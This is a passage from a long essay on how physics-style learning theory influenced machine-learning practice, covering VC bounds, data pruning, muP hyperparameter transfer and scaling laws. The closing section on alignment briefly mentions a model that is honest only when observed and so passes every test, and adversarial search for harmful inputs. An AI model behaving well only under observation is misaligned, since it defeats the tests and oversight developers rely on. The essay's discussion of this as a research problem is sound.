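The dates only partly fit this explanation. The physicists' work peaked in the early 1990s, while interest in neural networks was still growing. Haigh recalls that computer scientists of the mid-1990s saw neural networks as "a new, exciting thing". A leading 1995 textbook devoted one of its 27 chapters to them, and in 1996 a manufacturer built Bell Labs' digit recogniser into its commercial cheque-reading machines. People enthusiastic about networks therefore had several years to take up Gardner's capacity and the learning curves. The decline in interest affected later results more. Saad and Solla published their equations in 1995, and Amari published his main paper on the natural gradient in 1998, when support vector machines were taking over.

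*Machine Learning* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts how artificial intelligence moved from a great variety of approaches in the 1980s to the integration of statistics and probability. That shift should have helped the statistical physics of learning, which was itself built on probability.

### Success on a test set

The statistical approaches were attractive partly because they worked on real data. One of Haigh's examples is IBM's research on speech recognition, which began in the 1970s. While other groups tried to give computers knowledge of language, IBM's group counted how often one word follows another in a very large amount of text. This text included 100 million words of legal documents that the company had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By about 1992, such statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules for analyzing sentences.

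Cristianini (2014) draws on Thomas Kuhn's philosophy of science to argue that members of a field learn from its success stories which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like, so the field's goals change when new success stories replace the old ones. A typical success for a physicist was an exact solution of a model, confirmed by simulating the same model, while people building classifiers counted a lower error on a shared test set as success. The exact learning curve of a committee machine met the physicists' standard, but it did not improve anyone's score on the ZIP-code digits.

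This preference was older than the physicists' interest in networks. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces it to engineers who worked on pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s, often with military money, to read the numbers on cheques or find tanks in aerial photographs. By the late 1960s, most of them no longer cared whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified well. Jones also quotes Vapnik's distinction, in induction, between realists, who try to discover how nature generates the data, and instrumentalists, who look only for a function that predicts well. Vapnik thought the instrumentalist approach had been crucial to the success of pattern recognition.

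This explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for the general neglect and predicts which results would be exceptions. Centring the inputs made training faster on the first attempt, and enlarging the margin lowered the error on handwritten digits, so both passed the test that practitioners applied to everything else.

### Why worst-case theory did better

Worst-case theory makes a good comparison, because it became the standard theory of machine learning even though its numbers were much further from the truth. The ZIP-code digits show how much further. Suppose that a perceptron with 256 weights has to separate two categories and fits all m = 7,291 training images. A standard form of the VC bound then guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that

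error ≤ (2/m)[d log₂(2em/d) + log₂(2/δ)]

where d is the VC dimension, here 256, and e is about 2.718. At 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 51%, so the engineer learns only that the perceptron may be no better than a coin toss. Guaranteeing an error of 5% would take about 115,000 images.

The physicists' formula for the maximum-margin perceptron, 0.5 divided by the number of examples per weight, predicts an error of 1.8%. Breiman reports actual errors of 4.1% for a support vector machine, 5.1% for a neural network designed for the task and 6.2% for a random forest. These classifiers were more flexible than a perceptron and had to tell ten digits apart, so the comparison is rough. Still, the physicists' formula was off by a few percentage points and the VC bound by more than forty, so practitioners cannot have chosen between the two theories on numerical accuracy.

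But the physicists' number was too low, which is the more harmful way to be wrong. An engineer who promised a customer an error of 1.8% would have been in trouble, while relying on a ceiling of 51% was safe. The bounds also stayed consistent with evidence that might have contradicted a more precise theory, such as the handwriting networks that generalised well with fewer examples than weights. Haussler and colleagues report Vapnik's conjecture that training reaches only a limited part of the functions that a network can represent, which would make the network's effective dimension much smaller. The conjecture was reasonable, and it reconciled the theory with the evidence without making a new numerical prediction.

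Worst-case theory also required much less of its users. Breiman notes that it assumes only that the examples are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. An engineer could hope that this was roughly true of digits, medical records or radar signals, and so avoid working out a new theory for each.

Another advantage was that it divided the work. Martin and Mahoney point out that it separates the statistical question of how rich a family of classifiers the data can support from the computational question of how to find the best member of that family. A specialist in optimisation could then write a faster algorithm without knowing anything about the data. In the physicists' calculations, the error depends jointly on the algorithm, the noise and the input distribution. This is often more realistic, but it leaves an outsider no separate part to improve.

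Finally, the theory was associated with a successful machine. Breiman wrote that Vapnik's bounds "led to support vector machines", which had proved more accurate than neural networks. This slightly overstates the bounds' role. For a machine that uses all products of up to four pixels, d is about 186 million, so the bound above guarantees nothing. But the theory did provide a reason to believe that a classifier with an enormous number of weights can still generalise if something else, such as the margin, constrains it. Support vector machines were also convenient, because their training problem has no poor local minima and users could choose the penalty for violating the margin by trying a few values on held-out examples.

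So practitioners mostly adopted the machine, and far fewer of them used the bounds. In 1995, after refereeing papers for NIPS, Breiman wrote that mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning, and that even a generous list of the useful theories would be very short. According to *Precision is not accuracy*, a post on a machine learning blog, both experienced theoreticians and applied researchers who have given up on mathematics agree that the mathematics in conference papers is "often of questionable value". The physicists' failure to influence practice is less surprising if nearly all theory of the period failed in the same way.

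Worst-case theory lost some of its appeal in 2016, when Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks can memorise random labels. Martin and Mahoney explain why this seemed strange to people who had learned the subject from support vector machines. Suppose a support vector machine classifies 90% of its training examples correctly, and someone then randomises a tenth of the labels. According to the textbooks, proper tuning should stop it from memorising the wrong labels, and its accuracy should drop to about 80%, but deep networks memorise such labels anyway.

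Martin and Mahoney proposed returning to the physicists' theory and describing a deep network by two quantities, a load and a temperature. Noise in the labels lowers the effective load, and stopping the training early raises the effective temperature. A small change in either can push the network across a boundary beyond which it generalises badly, and changing the number of training steps can bring it back. They call these quantities control parameters because a practitioner can adjust them, and remark that the VC dimension is not one. This is an advantage over the bounds, but their picture is only qualitative. It does not locate the boundary for a given network, and engineers already used early stopping.

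### Understanding as a goal

It may be unfair to judge the physicists by their influence on engineering, since many of them wanted to understand learning rather than improve it. The statistician Bradley Efron defended that aim in his 2001 reply to Breiman, writing that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes", and then to build better ones (quoted in *Remembering Leo Breiman*). John Hertz, who had worked on weight decay and committee machines, judged the theory in a similar spirit in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* (2002), a review of the field's main textbook. He wrote that the physicists' typical-case results "complemented nicely" the worst-case analyses and that hundreds of studies had given new insight into learning systems, but he did not mention any effect on practice.

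On this view, understanding can reasonably come late. When a talk compared machine learning to alchemy, LeCun replied that inventions have nearly always preceded the theories that explain them, as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and radio preceded information theory. Theories that come later can still be useful. Communications engineers could use Shannon's limit to work out how much better their codes could still become, and they spent decades closing the gap.

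The physicists probably also had more influence than the citations suggest, since engineers could centre their inputs or query a committee without knowing where the idea came from. Nobody can say how much borrowing went unrecorded. But these two methods are among the few results that gave engineers something definite to do. Unrecorded borrowing is therefore unlikely to have added much to the influence of the other results, such as storage capacities or exact learning curves.

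Other researchers cared about some of the questions the physicists were working on. In 1995 Breiman also listed several things he wanted a theory of neural networks to explain, including why networks with very many weights don't overfit, why training doesn't end in poor local minima, and when to stop training. The physicists' work on the peak in test error and on plateaus gave partial answers to the first two questions, but only for a known teacher and random inputs. Breiman still wanted a theory in 2001, when he recalled giving part of a recent paper on ensembles of trees the heading "My kingdom for some good theory".

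His question about overfitting came up again after the experiments with random labels, and *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, in Communications of the ACM, says that it "has come to animate the theory of deep learning". By then many of the physicists had turned to other problems. Hertz had already suggested in 2002 that readers who learned the methods might join the work on error-correcting codes and hard optimisation problems, where an exact calculation was more likely to lead to an algorithm people wanted.

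## Choosing which training examples to keep

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) revived the teacher-student perceptron to guide a practical decision, which training examples to use. A deep network's error usually falls as a power of the number of examples, often a small one. The paper notes that going from 3% to 2% error might take ten times as much data. This suggests that most examples repeat what the others already show, so training on a well-chosen subset might work as well as training on all the data.

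Engineers had already acted on this idea. Mariya Toneva and colleagues counted how often a network unlearns each example during training. A later score, EL2N, is the average size of the errors that about ten briefly trained networks make on an example. Its inventors kept only the examples with the highest scores and discarded half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Another group used disagreement within a large ensemble of networks to discard 20% of ImageNet. These methods kept the hard examples and discarded the easy ones, but nobody had a theory of when this should work.

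### A perceptron trained on selected examples

Sorscher and colleagues started with a pool of random inputs labelled by a teacher perceptron. They briefly trained a student, the probe, on the pool and scored each example by its distance from the probe's dividing surface. The closer an example was to the surface, the harder it was considered. They then trained a new maximum-margin perceptron on only the hardest fraction f of the pool.

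Selection changes the input distribution only along the direction of the probe's weights. Gardner's calculation therefore still works once it includes one more order parameter, the overlap between the new student and the probe. The resulting error curves matched simulations with 200 weights.

The theory predicts that whether to keep easy or hard examples depends on the size of the pool. With few examples, keeping the easy ones works better. Random inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so a student with few examples ends up close to the Hebbian solution. There, an example's push towards the teacher is proportional to its distance from the teacher's surface, but the size of its random push barely depends on that distance. An example near the surface therefore contributes mostly noise.

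With a large pool, it is better to keep the hard examples, because the student already classifies the easy ones correctly and only inputs near the surface can show where it still differs from the teacher. Sorscher and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the reversal because they started with large data sets.

The second prediction is that how fast the error falls depends on whether f stays fixed as the pool grows. If f stays fixed, the error eventually follows the usual power law. If f shrinks, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept, because each new example keeps supplying a steady amount of information, as in query by committee. Here that amount approaches 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits, which is more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no label can hold. The rest comes from the selection itself, since knowing that an example lies near the teacher's surface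 helps to locate the surface.

This requires a nearly perfect probe. If the probe's weights are at an angle θ to the teacher's, an example exactly on the probe's surface is still typically about sin θ away from the teacher's surface. Selecting more finely than that gains nothing, and the power law returns. At an angle of 10°, where the probe has 5.6% error, keeping less than 24% of a large pool doesn't help. At 20°, where it has 11% error, the limit is 46%.

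### Tests on image networks

Sorscher and colleagues also found the reversal in an 18-layer network trained on parts of CIFAR-10. Keeping hard examples helped if the initial data set was large and hurt if it was small. On CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, the error fell faster than a power law when they selected more strictly from larger pools. The quality of the probe mattered as predicted. On SVHN, the error stayed above a power-law limit with a probe trained for 4 passes through the data, but fell below it with one trained for 40 passes.

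ImageNet was the hardest test. The table shows how often the right answer was among a network's five best guesses. Training on all the data gave 90.8%.

| Score used for selection | 80% of data kept | 60% of data kept |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| Memorisation | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Distance from cluster centre | 90.5% | 88.5% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.3% | 89.4% |
| EL2N, one network | 90.3% | 88.5% |
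| Errors by ten different models | 89.1% | 88.5% |

The memorisation score measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if that image was in its training set. It did best at 80% but takes an enormous amount of computation. Sorscher and colleagues developed the cluster score as an alternative that needs little computation. It groups images by the features of a network trained without labels, and counts an image as hard if it lies far from the centre of its group.

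The best scores made it possible to discard 20% of ImageNet with almost no loss of accuracy. Memorisation lost 0.2 percentage points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. But discarding 20% at random lowered accuracy by only about one point, so a good score could improve on it only slightly. At 60%, every method lost at least 1.5 points. Ensemble disagreement had also made it possible to discard 20% before there was a theory, so the theory did not raise the share of ImageNet that engineers could discard.

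One likely reason for the modest gain is that ImageNet's creators had already removed many uninformative images. The scores were also imperfect. They ranked most images in some categories as easy, so selection left those categories nearly empty. Sorscher and colleagues had to keep at least half as many images in each category as they would have kept by pruning all categories equally. Analyzing a perceptron with two equally common classes would not reveal this problem.

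The paper by Sorscher and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023) soon tested its conclusions in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* and found the same reversal by a different mathematical method. They also trained logistic regression on 34,345 images, each described by 2,048 features. Training on about 40% of the images could match training on all of them, and some selections did better. But in some settings choosing only the very hardest examples failed badly, and a more accurate probe did not always lead to a better selection. They call the connection between the practical scores of 2022 and the perceptron calculation "indirect".

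*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that score-based selection cannot beat the power law because it fails once 30% or less of the data remains. The paper reports that random choice outperforms most existing methods in that range. The perceptron theory also predicts this kind of limit when the probe is imperfect, but a deep network has no single angle from which to calculate that limit.

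### How few examples are enough

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, used the replica method to find the best selection for a student trained by least squares. The probe is perfect, and the pool has many more examples P than the student has weights N. If the student trains on k examples from a thin band near the teacher's surface, Dohmatob's formulas give an error ε of

ε² ≈ k²N / (24πP²(k − N))

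The factor k² appears because keeping more examples requires a wider band. The factor 1/(k − N) appears because test error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights. Setting k = 2N balances these two effects best and gives an error of about 0.23N/P.

With 1,000 weights and a million examples, this means training on only 2,000 of them. The error is 0.023%, compared with about 0.76% for least squares on the whole pool. The band leaves out the examples closest to the surface. Those in the band lie at nearly equal distances from the surface, so a linear student can fit their labels almost exactly. Keeping those closest examples as well raises the error only slightly, to 0.027%.

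The improvement is less impressive compared with other ways of training. A maximum-margin perceptron trained on the whole pool has an error of about 0.05%, so most of the gain comes from correcting a weakness of least squares, which pushes the output for every example toward exactly +1 or −1. The lowest error any procedure can reach from the labels alone is 0.044%. Training on the selected examples gives a lower error only because the probe already encodes the teacher's surface.

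Dohmatob points out that 2N is also Gardner's storage capacity. This may be a coincidence, because the formula's factor of two comes from balancing the width of the band against the peak and involves no random labels. Halving the error still requires twice as many examples to choose from, so selection saves training time here but doesn't remove the need to collect data.

When examples are scarce, the best selection keeps the easiest 54% of them, but the benefit is small. With 10,000 weights and 100 examples, this selection lowers the error from about 47.5% to 47.1%.

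### Labels from another model

Developers increasingly train models on data that other models have labelled or written. Repeated training on such data can make each model worse than the last, a problem called model collapse. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) adapts the perceptron model to this problem by separating the true rule from an imperfect labeller and from the selector that decides which examples to keep.

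If the labeller is good and examples are plentiful, the selector should keep hard examples. If the labeller is poor but the selector is good, it should keep easy ones. The labeller makes mistakes only on inputs between its own dividing surface and the true one, so most wrong labels fall among the hard examples.

To test this, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a network on part of ImageNet, then used it to label and select images for a new network. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first network was trained on only 160,000 images. With 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better and came close to training on the real labels. In another experiment, a network trained repeatedly on its own labels got worse from round to round, but keeping only hard examples with valid labels prevented the decline.

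Selection can also help when the student predicts a number instead of a class. If the labeller's weights point in the wrong direction, more data alone cannot remove the resulting error. Dohmatob proved in 2026 that a selector aligned with the true rule can remove part of this error by keeping a tiny share of easy examples. The remaining excess error shrinks slowly with more data. Going from 100 to 10,000 examples per weight reduces its main term by only about 30%.

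The selector in these calculations has access to the true rule that the student is supposed to learn. For some tasks, engineers can substitute a compiler that rejects faulty programs or a checker that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution. These tools can check whether an example is correct without measuring its difficulty.

### Selecting text

Text is more difficult because the hardest examples may be garbage. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) ranked 7.6 billion tokens of web text with three scores and trained small language models on different parts of each ranking. Perplexity, which measures how badly an existing language model predicts a passage, was the simplest score and worked best. Training on the middle half of the perplexity ranking improved the new model's perplexity on test text by about 1% compared with training on everything, and the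 middle 30% did almost as well. EL2N and a memorisation score, which measured how much of a passage a model could reproduce word for word, both did worse, and selecting by memorisation never beat training on the full data set.

Keeping examples from the middle of the ranking worked best, whereas the perceptron theory of 2022 had mainly compared the two ends. In that theory the teacher never makes a mistake, so even the hardest examples are labelled correctly, but a web page that no model can predict may contain nothing worth learning. Marion and colleagues trained the small models for the same number of steps whatever the size of the data set, so keeping fewer examples did not save computing time.

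Results on mathematical reasoning seem to fit the theory better, but the evidence is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues reinterpreted published scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model trained on 1,000 carefully chosen solutions scored 56.7% on the 2024 problems, while one trained on the full pool of 59,000 scored 53.3%. On the hardest problems, scores rose from 28.4% after 1,000 examples to 64.9% after a million. Dohmatob and colleagues explain this by treating the original language model as the labeller, good at most problems but poor at the hardest. But they also mention that a larger model, such as DeepSeek's R1, writes the solutions in these training sets, so the original model's ability doesn't determine whether the labels are right. They also applied the theory to these scores only after the results were known.

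Developers of large language models have relied mainly on rules to filter training text. Marion and colleagues list filters that remove repetitive text, unusual characters, pages in the wrong language, blocked websites and documents that are too short or too long. Developers have also trained classifiers to recognise useful text, and they commonly compare filters by training small models on the results. None of these methods came from work on the perceptron, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues still listed "predictive tools for dataset design" among the goals of a future theory.

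Trial and error therefore came before theory, both in the early scores for images and in the filters for text. The theory added the prediction that the best choice of examples reverses as the data set grows or the labels improve, which the earlier scores had not shown. An engineer can use this prediction without knowing the teacher, by comparing easy, middling and hard examples in small training runs and repeating the comparison when the data set grows much larger. The perceptron analysis does not predict the data set size at which the reversal will happen in a particular network.

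## Choosing the learning rate and size of large models

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they must choose its settings in advance. Theory has helped them set the learning rate and the size of the random initial weights. They decide how large the model should be and how much text to train it on using patterns measured in experiments, which nobody has yet derived from theory.

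### Signals in a random network

An untrained deep network passes its input through successive layers of random weights, and the signal can die out or become scrambled on the way. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated when this happens. Their method came from the physics of chaos, which Sompolinsky and two colleagues had applied to random networks with feedback in 1988.

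Suppose each layer has n neurons, the weights have variance σ_w²/n, the biases have variance σ_b², and each neuron passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped function g. In a wide layer, the weighted sums follow a normal distribution, so their variance q describes the strength of the signal. From one layer to the next, it changes according to

q → σ_w²⟨g(√q z)²⟩ + σ_b²

where the average is over a standard normal variable z. The variance typically settles within about four layers. After that, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two very similar signals by

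χ = σ_w²⟨g′(√q z)²⟩

If χ is below 1, all inputs gradually become indistinguishable. If it is above 1, even nearly identical inputs drift apart. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer matched these equations.

*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) showed that χ also controls the gradients that training sends back through the network. These gradients vanish if χ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. When χ is below 1, the squared distance between two signals shrinks by a factor of e every 1/|ln χ| layers. In experiments with 10 to 300 layers, networks could train at depths up to about six times that number of layers. The limit is about 57 layers at χ = 0.9 and about 600 at χ = 0.99, so a very deep network needs initial weights that bring χ close to 1. The theory also predicted that dropout, which switches off units at random during training, limits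 depth. Dropping only 1% of the units kept networks with more than about 100 layers from training.

This analysis does not cover rectified linear units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative and so halve the mean square of the signal on average. Over 50 layers, weights with a variance of 1/n therefore shrink the mean square by a factor of about 10¹⁵, while a variance of 2/n preserves it. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) extends the result to units with multiplicative noise, for which the best variance is 2/n divided by the mean square of the noise. But Kaiming He and colleagues had already derived the 2/n rule in 2015 with a shorter calculation, and engineers were using it. Batch normalisation and residual connections, which appeared the same year, made the exact initial variance less important.

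### How the learning rate should change with width

The calculations above describe a network before its first training step. Once training starts, the learning rate matters at least as much, and the best rate for a small network can work poorly for a large one. In one test on CIFAR-10, widening the hidden layers from 256 to 8,192 units changed the best rate by roughly a factor of ten.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) explained the problem by letting the width go to infinity. With the usual settings, the output of a network grows without limit as the width increases, unless the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/width. But at that rate the hidden units of a very wide network barely change, so it learns no new features. The paper showed the effect on a task where a network learns a vector for each word. A very wide network that could not learn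 features placed the vectors for American cities and states almost at random, while one that could learn features separated the two groups.

The maximal update parameterisation (μP) scales each layer separately, so that every layer's activity changes as much as possible without diverging. The rule for a network with one hidden layer of n units follows from a short argument. Suppose the engineer uses Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts for the size of each weight's gradient and so changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step.

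- **Input weights.** Each hidden unit adds up a fixed number of inputs, so one step changes its sum by an amount that does not depend on n. The learning rate can stay the same.
- **Output weights.** The output adds up n hidden units, and Adam moves all n weights in directions that push the output the same way. The total change is proportional to ηn, so the learning rate must be proportional to 1/n.
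- **Initial output weights.** Training also changes the hidden units, each in the direction that its output weight favours. The effect on the output is proportional to the sum of the sizes of all n output weights. With the usual variance of 1/n, this sum grows as √n. To keep it constant, the variance must be proportional to 1/n².

In deeper networks, the weights between two hidden layers need a learning rate and an initial variance that are both proportional to 1/n. Making such a network ten times wider therefore requires these changes:

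| Weights | Learning rate | Initial variance |
|---|---|---|
| Input to hidden | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden to hidden | divided by 10 | divided by 10 |
| Hidden to output | divided by 10 | divided by 100 |

For example, in a network with 100 hidden units whose activities are about 1, one step on the output weights at a learning rate of 0.001 changes the output by about 0.1. With 1,000 units, the same rate would change it by about 1, but a rate of 0.0001 for the output weights brings the change back to 0.1. Lowering the rate for the whole network would also keep the output stable, but the hidden units would then learn ten times more slowly. The learning rates in the table follow the pattern that Le Cun and colleagues suggested for ordinary gradient descent in 1991.

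### Tuning a small model to train a large one

If the best settings no longer depend on width, an engineer can find them on a small model and copy them to a large one. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) by tuning a model with 13 million parameters and using its settings to train BERT-large, a language model with 350 million. The resulting model outperformed the published BERT-large, and the search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. Without μP, copying settings between the same two models made training diverge.

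"Tensor Programs V" describes tuning a model with 40 million parameters and transferring the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning the small model took 7% as much computation as the final training run. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings, and performed about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. The comparison with the rerun is not entirely fair, because the rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention and ran at lower numerical precision.

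μP was less reliable when the number of layers changed. Modern networks consist of blocks that each add their output to a running total, so more blocks make the total change faster. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared two ways to compensate. Going from 2 to 128 layers, an engineer can divide each block's output by 64, the increase in depth, or by 8, its square root. Yang and others had argued that dividing by the square root works best in practice and that settings cannot truly transfer across depth.

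Dey and colleagues found that dividing by the full increase in depth let the best learning rate transfer from 2 to 128 layers. Dividing by only the square root of that increase makes each block learn little more than a linear correction to its initial behaviour, which wastes much of the benefit of depth. Compared with μP, their rule saved 11.8% of the computation for models with 1.9 billion parameters when each method used its best shape, and 34.4% for models with 179 layers.

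### Why transfer works

Tuning the learning rate on a small model is useful only if the best learning rate stops changing with width before the loss does. If the loss had stopped changing too, there would be no reason to train a large model. It is not obvious why the learning rate should settle first, and *Tensor Programs V* left the question open. Soufiane Hayou partly answered it in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025), proving that for deep linear networks under μP, the best learning rate approaches a positive constant as width grows.

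The best learning rate may converge as models get wider, but too slowly for a rate tuned on a small model to be useful on a large one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) derives how fast it must converge. Suppose that, as the width n grows, the best achievable loss approaches its limit as n^(−a) and the best learning rate approaches its own as n^(−b). A small error in the learning rate raises the loss in proportion to the error's square, so transferring the rate from a small model beats tuning the large model directly if 2b is greater than a. In language models trained with Adam, most of the fall in loss came from a few directions in each weight matrix, and progress along these was almost the same at every width. Ghosh and colleagues conjecture that these directions determine the best learning rate, while the many others account for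 the advantage of larger models.

The derivation of μP also assumes that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width goes to infinity, but developers train larger models for longer. Theorists have begun to study very simple models in which width and training time grow together, as in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026).

Experiments on language models raise a more basic doubt about the explanation. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that each weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, which makes its effects on the layer's output add up in proportion to the width. In Llama-style models, this held only briefly at the start of training. A batch of about a million tokens pushes the weights in so many directions that the update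 lines up only weakly with any one input. For the rest of training, a wide network needs about the same relative change in its weights per step as a narrow one, and μP makes that change too small.

Weight decay can correct this. In AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use for language models, each step also multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. The weights eventually reach a size at which this shrinkage balances their growth, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). If a network becomes 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16, which divides the fraction by 4. Multiplying λ by 16 restores it. Several groups had already found by experiment that μP works better with this adjustment, although it cancels μP's scaling later in training.

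μP then acts mainly as an extra warm-up that keeps the first steps small. Kosson and colleagues could largely replace it with a warm-up that rises exponentially, but a longer version of the usual linear warm-up did not work as well.

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared μP with a simpler scheme that divides every layer's learning rate by the width. The two schemes differ in four ways, and Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations on models with up to about a billion parameters. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from not shrinking the embedding layer's learning rate as the width grows. This layer looks up a vector for each token and does not sum across the width, so its rate should not shrink. Correcting this one rate made the simpler scheme transfer about as well as μP, and lowering it in μP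 made training unstable.

This result partly supports the theory, since μP prescribes an unchanged learning rate for input weights. It also suggests that engineers can ignore most of the other prescriptions, at least with AdamW. The evidence on weight decay is less consistent. Kalra and Barkeshli's most stable versions transferred well without it, and when they gave larger models more data, stronger weight decay made transfer less robust. They ran each configuration only once, and nobody yet knows how best to scale weight decay in that setting.

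### Did engineers need the theory?

In 2026, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described μP as the notable exception to deep learning theory's lack of practical results, but doubted that it owed much to theory. Chan argued that engineers could find such rules by experiment or derive them from toy models, and reported that language model engineers say they have not found the theory useful.

The point about toy models is right, as the short argument for one hidden layer shows. But a toy model that gives the correct scaling still explains it. The objection counts mainly against the long proofs behind μP, which engineers could do without.

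Engineers can also find the rule by experiment, but this is harder. Developers such as DeepSeek have fitted formulas for how the best learning rate changes with scale. Kalra and Barkeshli point out that this requires searches that use a lot of compute, and that the formula may fail outside the range of the data. An engineer who fits a single learning rate for the whole network also has no reason to suspect that the embedding layer needs a different one. The standard settings in common software had the wrong scaling for years, although anyone could have run the experiment.

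There is also considerable evidence that developers have used μP. Kosson and colleagues list several language models whose published recipes used variants of it, including models from Cerebras, Cohere and the Falcon team. Configuration files suggest that xAI used it for Grok-2, and Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. The evidence is weaker for other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a paper on μP, but the citation does not show that OpenAI trained the model with it.

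Chan soon viewed the theory more favourably after reading the work on signals in random networks, which uses one equation per layer to track a wide network's activity. Yang had collaborated with Schoenholz, and μP's mathematics grew out of that work. Chan had seen μP as one brilliant individual's achievement, but now saw it as the product of a research tradition that had made cumulative progress and whose predictions had been confirmed.

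### Dividing a budget between model and data

No comparable theory told developers how large to make their models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the loss of many language models and found that it fell as a power of the model's size, the amount of text and the computing budget. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the loss of more than 400 models with

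loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Training takes about 6ND operations. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% larger model and 1% more data would reduce it equally. They estimated a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. Because these are fairly close, the model and the data should grow at about the same rate, which led to the common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. A budget of 1.2 × 10²² operations then pays for a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. A budget a hundred times larger pays for ten times as much of each.

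This changed how developers divided computation between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any extra computation for a larger model. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it performed better on most tasks.

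Later developers often chose even smaller models and more text, because smaller models cost less to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Researchers still use 20 tokens per parameter as a reference point, as Dey and colleagues did, and they also fit scaling laws for batch size and weight decay.

### Control without explanation

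A scaling law lets developers predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text, both of which they control, before they pay for training. It doesn't explain why the relationship holds. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which people also used before anyone could derive them, and list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. Developers can use the laws without a derivation because they can measure the exponents on small models, whereas they can't measure the overlap with an unknown teacher.

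Measurements can be misleading, though, if other settings are wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference between their advice and Kaplan's to a learning-rate schedule that was too long for Kaplan's shorter runs, which made training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues had also found that a model should be about 100 times as wide as deep, and many developers adopted this ratio. Dey and colleagues argue that the deeper models in that comparison were at a disadvantage because their settings were not scaled for depth. With Dey and colleagues' scaling rule, models only about 10 times as wide as deep came close to the best performance. A theory of how to scale the settings can therefore make the measurements more reliable.

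An explanation would also help predict where a measured trend will stop. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer networks under μP on an artificial task in which the labels depend on only a few directions in the input. The best learning rate at widths up to 8,192 was clearly far from the best one for wider networks. An engineer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of the change.

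## Theories of learning applied to alignment

A theory that helps developers choose a learning rate is useful if it lowers a model's average error. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, requires developers to know how one particular trained model will behave. Most calculations in the physics tradition instead concern a typical network trained on typical data.

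Averages also hide rare failures. Suppose a model passes all of 10,000 safety tests. If the tests resemble real use, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures daily, and people who search for harmful inputs will find them much faster than they would turn up by chance. A model's goals are even harder to test, because nobody can measure them directly. A model that has learned to be honest only when observed can give the same answers in every test as one that has learned to be honest.

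Developers still find out whether a model is aligned mostly by training it and then testing it. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wants principled reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, particularly reasons to expect that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations developers cannot control.

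### Singular learning theory

Timaeus's approach builds on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. The theory uses the physicists' partition function but not their large-system limit. Watanabe kept the network's size fixed and let only the number of examples go to infinity.

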